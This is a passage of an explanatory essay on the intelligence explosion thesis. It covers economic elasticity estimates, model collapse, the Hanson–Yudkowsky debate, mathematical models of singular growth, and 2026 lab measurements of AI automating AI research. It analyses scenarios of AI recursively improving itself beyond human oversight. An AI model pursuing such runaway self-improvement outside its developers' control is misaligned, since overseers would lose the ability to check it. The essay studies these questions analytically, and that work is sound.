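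They don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of the training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. They conclude that computing power may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments at the frontier, but matters less if researchers can learn enough from small ones. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the 2025 findings inconclusive and propose better tests. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a great deal, the elasticity is low.

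### Davidson's case for a software-only explosion

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust elasticities from the rest of the economy. Economists typically estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because firms reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, and fast AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. The usual estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The survey is small and its answers are guesses, but it is more relevant to AI research than the figure of 0.7, which is about factories.

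He next argues that research needs experiments, not chips as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs grow during an explosion. The obvious reply is that the most advanced models improve too. If a company has enough chips for ten full-sized training runs and its software becomes twice as efficient, each run produces a better model, but the company can still do only ten runs.

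Davidson answers that small experiments may be enough. He adds that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that the number of near-frontier experiments does not strictly limit progress. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Chan and colleagues note that some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains with little. Some of the progress that seems to come from researchers' work may therefore have needed the extra chips.

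A low elasticity for raw computing power is hard to reconcile with companies' demand for chips. The formula is symmetrical, so at 0.5 unlimited chips with a fixed number of researchers would also no more than double output. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while the staff of leading companies has grown two- to threefold in recent years. If chips were such a poor substitute for researchers, the extra ones should be nearly worthless by now, but companies still compete for them. Measuring computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows avoids this problem, because that number hasn't grown in the same way. So the disagreement is mostly about whether researchers can learn what works in large models by testing small ones.

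Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. He thinks an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would surely speed up software progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. They could design better experiments, tune every part of the software or find approaches that need fewer experiments, and only one of these routes has to work. His estimate is largely a judgement, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

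He settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 and expects computing power to matter little until a late stage. That stage looks closer in the table, where 1,000 times the labour makes research only about 10 times as fast at the lower figure and 32 times as fast at the higher one. Labour might grow a thousandfold almost at once, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and such companies employ thousands.

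Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software gains alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent software progress from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year for leading models. At those rates, the same gain would take 5 to 12.6 years, so progress would have to run at about 5 to 13 times its recent speed for the whole year, and faster still if ideas kept getting harder to find. An elasticity of 0.71 would rule out most of those speeds, but one of 0.83 would not.

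### Learning without a teacher

A system that improves itself also has to find out whether it has improved. Zhang and colleagues review what happens when it relies only on itself. If developers train each model on text written by the previous one, the output becomes less varied with every generation, a process known as model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand concerns a particular subject, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. Even if the model reproduces the proportions accurately, there is a 37% chance that none of the sentences mentions the subject. In that case, the successor never learns about it and can't pass it on. Research they cite found that even a tiny share of model-written text can cause collapse, and that a larger training set doesn't fix it.

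When a language model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers are right, the revisions often make its reasoning worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, still depends on human-written tests to tell which versions are better.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and every change to it, whether the change is an improvement. People and machines can still prove or measure that many particular changes help. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it is beneficial, so it passes over any useful change whose benefit it can't prove. Builders of practical systems have given up on such proofs and use tests.

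They also argue formally that a fully autonomous self-improver must be able to recover and modify an adequate description of itself. They find no evidence that today's language models can do this completely. The requirement matters less for the broader kind of recursive self-improvement, because a company that trains a new model from scratch doesn't need the old model to understand its own inner workings.

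An automatic checker can supply what self-criticism lacks. Suppose a model solves a certain type of mathematical problem 10% of the time. If it learned from all its answers, 90% of the answers it learned from would be wrong. If it instead makes 20 independent attempts at each problem and a checker keeps only the correct ones, it will have at least one correct solution to 88% of the problems. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress in mathematics and coding this way, with models learning from whether their own attempts succeed. This also reduces the need for human writing, which is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment that is slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

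AI research falls somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources. Testing whether a change lets a finished model run faster on the same chips takes few, while testing whether a new architecture is better takes many more. They show how this could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process comes to need no computing power, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

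The same arithmetic applies to work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a range of tasks that can't easily replace one another, including some that only people can do.

In that model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI work and also shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. If that share doesn't shrink, there is a limit to how much additional AI work can speed up research. In the two-week cycle, if people's work takes up a fifth of the time, unlimited AI labour makes research five times as fast. If better AI cuts their share to a fiftieth, the limit rises to fifty times. An explosion therefore needs AI that keeps taking over new kinds of work, as well as more copies of existing AI.

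People can also slow the process deliberately. When Luuk made ten of the hundred steps in his digital field wait for authorisation, a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad hypotheses, so waiting for authorisation took up most of the rest.

### One system or a whole economy

The best-known debate about the intelligence explosion was partly about how much one system needs from everyone else. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held it in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky's institute published the posts in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for sudden, runaway self-improvement.

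Yudkowsky thought that a single system, perhaps built by a small team, could improve its own design until it surpassed the rest of the world. A chapter he published the same year, quoted by Luuk, includes the premise that after a critical point, self-improvement reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". He argued that earlier inventions had fed back only weakly into the process of inventing, because the human brain doing the inventing stayed the same. A machine that redesigned its own intelligence would remove that limit.

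Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements scattered across the economy, and that every innovator depends on improvements made by others. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving one another that it planned to outgrow all its competitors. Investors would want to know why it could do without the outside tools and ideas that every other company needs. He compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped that better computer tools would help people make still better ones, but whose group did not get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left his colleagues' brains unchanged. Hanson did expect growth to speed up dramatically, probably after people learned to emulate brains, but he expected this to happen across the economy, with no single project far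 ahead.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) modelled growth of this broader kind in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. In one version, nobody discovers anything new, and people invest part of the economy's output in more machines and more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing needed to match one human worker would cost about $15,000 if AI software were as efficient as the brain. On that assumption, an economy like America's would grow by more than 30% a year as long as it saved over a fifth of its output. This broader loop can pay for the chips it needs, but it is slower than a software loop because chip factories and data centres take years to build.

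Events since 2008 have gone against parts of both forecasts. The leading systems did not come from a small team working alone. Chan and colleagues write that AI companies employ thousands of researchers and, relative to the American economy, are investing more than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They also cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months, which fits Hanson's expectation that advances would spread. AI has been contributing to AI research for several years without a leap to superintelligence within weeks.

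Hanson was wrong to expect brain emulations to come first. He had also spoken warmly of Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, whereas today's systems acquired theirs through a few general learning methods. This result is closer to Yudkowsky's view that a powerful general design matters more than a collection of special tools. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself, was further evidence for his view. Hanson thought that one board game was weak evidence about general intelligence. Language models fit Hanson's view better in one respect, because they learned from text that millions of people had written.

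No AI system yet does all of AI research itself, which would be the main test of both forecasts. Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so one company could gain a lead before its rivals noticed. Whether it could keep that lead without buying many more chips depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

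## How fast growth can become and where it stops

Good's last unstated premise is that the self-improvement loop can keep speeding up and that its limit is far off. Solomonoff's speed explosion is a convenient test case. In it, computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because someone has to make and install the new chips. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months in total. After that, the machines finish each round of design work in less than a month but have to wait for the chips. The table shows computer speed as a multiple of its starting level.

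| Time passed | No minimum | At least one month per doubling | At least six months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 years | – | about 1.1 billion | 256 |

If each doubling takes at least one month, speed doubles 18 times in five years, an increase of about 260,000 times. But the growth settles into an ordinary exponential, and speed never becomes infinite.

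Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that people spend a fixed sum each year on machines that do computer science. In his model, the cost of computing halves every four years when only humans do the research, and every two years once machines have doubled the size of the research community. He counted from the time when hardware equal to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million, which he expected in about 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, the research community would become infinite about 11 years later. The wait would be less than five years with ten times that spending and more than 21 years with a tenth of it.

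Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually show that the equations have broken down, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years instead. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had become cheaper only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. His expectation that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

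### How little it takes to reach infinity

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed follows Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec found this result hard to remove from equations of this kind.

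He thought his assumption was too optimistic, since a new invention often makes an old one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened it so that computing power rose in simple proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential. But when he let the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge as well, total computing power rose with the square of knowledge, and growth became infinite again.

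Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that the infinite date moves further and further away as the growth exponent falls towards 1. He also found an equation that falls between exponential and singular growth:

rate of improvement = x × (1 + log x)

Here x is capability and log is the natural logarithm. The solution is doubly exponential, meaning the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, but capability never becomes infinite. Squaring the bracket makes growth singular again.

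Whether a curve reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it rises on the way. Suppose that three technologies start at 1 and all grow at first by 10% a year, compounded continuously:

| Years passed | Exponential | Singular, with a growth exponent of 1.1 | Doubly exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 595 |
| 30 | 20 | 35 | 194 million |
| 50 | 148 | 1,024 | about 10^64 |
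| 100 | 22,026 | infinite | about 10^9,565 |

The doubly exponential curve stays ahead of the singular one until just before year 100. By then, neither equation could still describe a real technology. Proving that AI progress will not be singular would therefore do little to reassure anyone worried about its speed.

### Why the length of the loop matters

All these equations treat growth as continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord objects that real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker 30 metres away, the volume jumps about every tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to reach it. Those steps are short enough for a continuous equation to work well, but one cycle of the loop in AI research can take months or years.

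If the growth exponent is 2, k is 1 a year and capability starts at 1, capability growing continuously reaches infinity after one year. If the system can instead use its improvements only once a year, and each year adds the square of its current capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at any date because it has grown in a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount.

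Compound interest shows the same effect on a smaller scale. At 100% annual interest, a dollar grows to $2 in a year if the bank adds interest once, and to about $2.72 if it adds interest continuously. With a growth exponent of 2, switching from annual to continuous compounding raises the result after one year from $2 to infinity.

Every generation in this example takes one year, while the doubling time falls from a year to about 34 days in the fifth year. Growth can never become infinite while each generation takes a year, though the doubling time alone might suggest that infinity is close.

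Ord then lets the generation time change from one turn to the next. He proves that growth is singular if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition:** infinitely many turns of the loop fit into a finite time. If the turns take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they don't. The first thousand turns take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4, and the total has no limit.
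- **The boundlessness condition:** capability would eventually pass every finite level if the loop kept turning. The gains can shrink, provided that their total has no limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the turns take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each turn multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048. By the end of the fourth turn, just over two years after the start, it is a 620-digit number. Yet the growth isn't singular, because the turns don't get shorter quickly enough.

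In the other case, the turns shorten slightly faster, with turn n taking 1/n^1.01 years and adding only 1/n to capability. Growth is singular, with capability reaching infinity after about 100 years. But if capability starts at 1, it has risen only a little over 200-fold after 90 years. The theorem classifies growth by where it would end if it continued forever, and in these two cases that classification is the opposite of what matters in practice.

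Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. He estimates that developing a successor to the current method of printing advanced chips takes decades, and that improving a model's main training takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds, but this leaves the model itself unchanged, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly.

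If there is any minimum generation time, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much the system gains from each generation. Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time was a narrow special case in the continuous equations, but in Ord's model it is the default whenever each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

World population is a real example of growth that once seemed to be heading for infinity, in this case in 2026. Sandberg (2009) reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that population has not fitted that curve since 1970. One later model removed the infinity by accounting for how fast people can reproduce, a limit on generation time in the term's original sense. Falling fertility also slowed growth, and *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) judged that a fundamental change already looked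 inevitable long before 2026.

### From human speed to a plateau

Ord describes four phases that an intelligence explosion might go through. As a numerical example, suppose that each turn of the loop doubles capability, that a turn takes a year when people do all the research, and that AI then makes each turn 10% shorter than the one before. Suppose also that no turn can take less than a month and that capability cannot exceed a billion times its starting level.

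| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential | One doubling a year |
| 1 | AI shortens the generation time | Super-exponential | 24 doublings in 9.2 years |
| 2 | The generation time reaches its minimum | Fast exponential | 12 doublings a year |
| 3 | Capability approaches its ceiling | Flattens out | Begins within about six months of phase 2 |

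Without a minimum, growth would become infinite after ten years. The singular equation is therefore accurate for the first 9.2 of those years, while capability rises about 17-million-fold. This is why Ord still finds such equations useful. Sandberg similarly argues that Newton's theory of gravity produces infinities but works well where they don't arise.

The phases depend on Ord's assumption that every turn multiplies capability by the same factor. If each turn added the same amount instead, growth would be linear once the generation time stopped falling. But Ord warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve didn't change. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

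### Kurzweil's rejection of infinite growth

Kurzweil did much to popularise the singularity, but he expected growth to remain finite, unlike in a mathematical singularity. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that growth rates would "still be finite but so extreme" that they would appear to tear the fabric of human history. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he added that neither computing power nor any other measurable quantity would become infinite. He allowed one speculative exception: a future civilisation might pass every finite limit by learning to create and colonise other universes.

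A year later, Kurzweil (2006) repeated the point in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his answer to the writer Kevin Kelly. He called discussions of infinity "not relevant" and explained that he had meant the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past. He also agreed with Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, so the "knee" he had written about can only be the point where growth starts to transform people's lives.

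Kurzweil had also discussed the mathematics with Vinge and Moravec in 2003. He preferred an equation in which the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A, where A is capability. This produces doubly exponential growth. He reasoned that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value rises with the number of users multiplied by that logarithm. Ord, who arrived at the same equation independently, quotes Kurzweil as finding it hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

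That is a good reason to expect the growth to stop, but it doesn't help much in choosing between equations for the next few decades, since an equation can describe growth well until the growth reaches a limit. Sandberg also found a weakness in Kurzweil's 2001 model, which assumed that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. If more knowledge also led to more computing resources, for instance by making the economy richer, the same equations would produce singular growth.

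### S-curves

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, object that technologies usually improve along an S-curve, in which progress accelerates at first, then slows and levels off instead of continuing into a singularity.

The simplest S-curve is logistic growth:

rate of improvement = r × X × (1 − X/K)

X is the level of the technology, r is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While X is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and so does growth. A similar term can stop singular growth. One contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity* remarked that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term because nothing works perfectly.

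The objection is right that growth levels off, but an S-curve can level off at any height, and its early part is almost no help in predicting that height. Suppose two technologies start at 1 and double every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a million. After five years they stand at 31 and 32, a difference that a small measuring error would hide. After ten years they stand at 506 and 1,023, and after fifteen at 970 and about 31,700.

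A new technology can also take over when an old one levels off. Kurzweil argues that exponential growth continues through such changes of paradigm, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but in *There will be no singularity* (2011) he replies that growth is slow between them, and he rules out runaway trends before the middle of the century.

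Those pauses have not always occurred. Sandberg cites 1975 research that found super-exponential overall growth in areas such as power, speed and typesetting, even though each technology followed its own S-curve. This can happen if the next technology takes off before the last one levels off.

But a series of S-curves can keep accelerating only if new ones keep arriving faster. Sandberg describes a model in which a city grows towards infinite size, runs short of resources and collapses unless an innovation restarts its growth. The larger the city, the sooner it needs the next innovation. If a new technology takes some minimum time to invent and put into use, the series will eventually stop accelerating, for the same reason that a minimum generation time prevents singular growth.

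The historical record is too ambiguous to show where humanity is on such a curve. According to Sandberg, Modis collected major turning points in evolution and history and found that their growing complexity best fitted one huge S-curve, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. Sandberg warns that such lists contain few data points, that recent events look more important because we know more about them, and that people can easily choose events that fit their expectations.

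Hanson's study of world output uses better-defined data. Sandberg reports that Hanson found three successive exponential phases in the data, with output doubling about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth has therefore sped up twice, by a factor of well over a hundred each time, without reaching a mathematical singularity. A third increase of similar size would make output double every week or two. Two transitions are very little evidence for a third, but they show that a steady growth rate can last for thousands of years and then give way to a much higher one.

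### Where the ceiling lies

The physical limits on computing are extremely high. In the *Epilogue*, Kurzweil puts the theoretical maximum for a one-kilogram computer at 10^42 calculations per second, about 10^16 times the power of all human brains combined. He estimates the universe could support about 10^90. Sandberg puts the storage limit for an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre at roughly 10^43 bits.

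Fast exponential growth would still reach such limits quickly. Kurzweil estimates one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, so a computer that started at that level could double its power about 86 times before reaching 10^42. At one doubling a month, that would take a little over seven years. After that, expanding into space would add computing power only slowly, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. A civilisation that had been expanding for 1,000 years would need another 260 to double the volume it could reach.

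Ord suggests several reasons a real explosion could stop much sooner. The best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network might use its computing power far less efficiently than some other kind of program. The available training data might lack knowledge that people find hard to put into words. An AI system could also become so large and complicated that each improvement was harder to make than the last, and stall before it reached the best design of its own kind.

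Some problems would remain hard for any intelligence. Suppose the work needed to find an exact solution to a planning problem doubles with every item added. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Or suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Solomonoff pointed out that predicting people's behavior is also hard because publishing a prediction can change what they do. If every possible forecast would lead people to act in a way that makes it wrong, no public forecast can be correct.

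These limits matter less than they seem to, because a more intelligent system can often avoid the hard version of a problem. For example, it could look for a nearly optimal plan instead of the best one, or build something that works in any weather instead of predicting the weather. It also doesn't need to solve every problem to become far more capable than people, just as people became much more powerful than other animals without perfect weather forecasts.

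Defenders of the thesis can therefore accept that there is a ceiling and still argue that it lies far above us. There is good evidence for this in the case of speed. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil notes that the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. How far above us the ceiling on ability lies depends on the task. Programs far surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, so people were nowhere near the ceiling in those games. But an ordinary adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better.

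AI research has no known ceiling of this kind, and the limits of physics do not set one. Kurzweil's figures are for calculations per second, and there is no agreed way to convert those into ability. If every tenfold increase in computing power brought the same modest gain, as Thorstad's examples from chess and weather prediction suggest, going from the computing power of one brain to that of a perfect one-kilogram computer would bring only 26 such gains. The limits of physics therefore leave plenty of room for an explosion, but they do not show that today's methods could produce one.

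More useful evidence would come from the research itself, such as whether the returns to each round of work are falling and how short the generation time can become. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report their generation times. But he also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be super-exponential, but the pattern could continue forever without capability reaching infinity.

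## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

In 2026, the frontier labs Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on how much of their own research AI does. They did nearly all of the measuring themselves, often with their own models as judges. Most of the figures describe how much work AI does, whereas the intelligence explosion thesis is about how much faster AI improves as a result.

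### What the labs report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Much of Claude's code may add to what people write instead of replacing it. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer added a day in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it.

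In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller.

The company also tests its models on research tasks. In one test, a model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which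 cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. The test shows that the models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

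In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise at a high level. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues cite the same rise but date the 1% to five months before August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster, points out in a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's data but completed none autonomously. Because the index counts only work that Claude leads, it can jump when many tasks cross that threshold at once, even if the models have improved only moderately.

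OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

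eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly notes that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and not how many researchers the agents could replace. An hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Agents also still need help: over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

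### Whether progress has become faster

Anthropic reported a more direct test in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from September 2026. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

This is compatible with the index. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time at all and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to lead half the work to double the pace in this way. But Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the finding suggests that either the fourfold gain staff reported was too high or delays elsewhere in the research limited its effect.

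METR (2026) had already questioned such surveys in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

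The Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside measure of progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Coding agents can hardly have caused that change, because Anthropic did not launch Claude Code until February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows no clear acceleration while automation was spreading through the labs. An acceleration might still appear later, since the models that benefit most from AI's work in the summer of 2026 may not be finished yet.

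Evidence about the quality of AI's research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, in which AI-generated research ideas earned high ratings relative to human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in taste and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. According to the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Benchmark problems also differ from those researchers face when training a real language model. The strong optimisation results fit the labs' account, in which AI carries out well-defined experiments well and people decide which ones are worth running. The weak debugging results suggest that AI also lacks abilities other than judgement.

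### Why more automation does not prove a self-sustaining loop

Two hypothetical companies each need 100 days of research to build their first AI model. Every later model takes 50% more work than the one before, because the easy improvements are gone. AI does its share of the work instantly, so the time each model takes depends on how much work is left for people.

| Model | Work needed (days) | Company A: AI's share | Company A: time (days) | Company B: AI's share | Company B: time (days) |
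|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 20% | 120 | 40% | 90 |
| 3 | 225 | 35% | 146 | 65% | 79 |
| 4 | 338 | 45% | 186 | 80% | 68 |
| 5 | 506 | 50% | 253 | 90% | 51 |

AI does a larger share of the work with each new model at both companies, but company A slows down while company B speeds up. Company A slows down because the share left to people shrinks by less than a third each time, and it would have to shrink by a third to keep the pace steady. AI still halves the time company A needs for its fifth model.

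*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that greater AI participation does not establish that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this into a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

reproduction number = (potential gain in research productivity × share that survives) ÷ increase in difficulty

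Suppose an improvement in AI could make research 10% more productive, but only half of that gain remains after testing, review and integration into the next model. If the same improvement makes further progress 8% harder, the reproduction number (the remaining gain divided by the added difficulty) is 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.6. Because this is below 1, the effect fades over successive models, whereas a number above 1 would make it grow.

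In Burtsev's basic model, spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing this number, so fast progress doesn't prove that there is a self-amplifying loop. Progress can also look slow after such a loop has begun, because when the number has only just passed 1, the loop amplifies gains too gradually to notice at first.

Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, so progress across the industry is self-amplifying. A calculation based on a single company could miss this, because each company's own figure of 0.7 is below 1.

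Bottlenecks seem to reduce the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction, along with repetition, will increase as companies add more agents and computing power. According to OpenAI's data, new security rules in August 2026 cut the computing power that its researchers allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, which suggests that a shortage of chips had also been holding back experiments.

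Anthropic argues that the loop could be powerful even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. If setting directions takes up 5% of the work, automating the rest could make research up to 20 times as fast. This is a good answer to the claim that AI without human judgement is unimportant. But the speedup depends on experiments, chips and reviewers keeping up, and evidence from inside the labs suggests that they already have trouble keeping up.

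### Cunningham and colleagues' calculation

Cunningham and colleagues used published estimates to work out how strong the loop is. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their calculations because people mean different things by it. As METR (2026) explains in a note on the paper, some apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for super-exponential growth or full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether progress would keep accelerating if nobody added researchers or chips. In their model, it would if:

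return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software > 1

They estimate the terms as follows:

1. **Return to research.** AI software has become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year. One doubling of effort has therefore brought about one doubling of efficiency, a returns ratio of 1.
2. **Response of capability to software.** On the Epoch index, models gain about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the software has the same effect.
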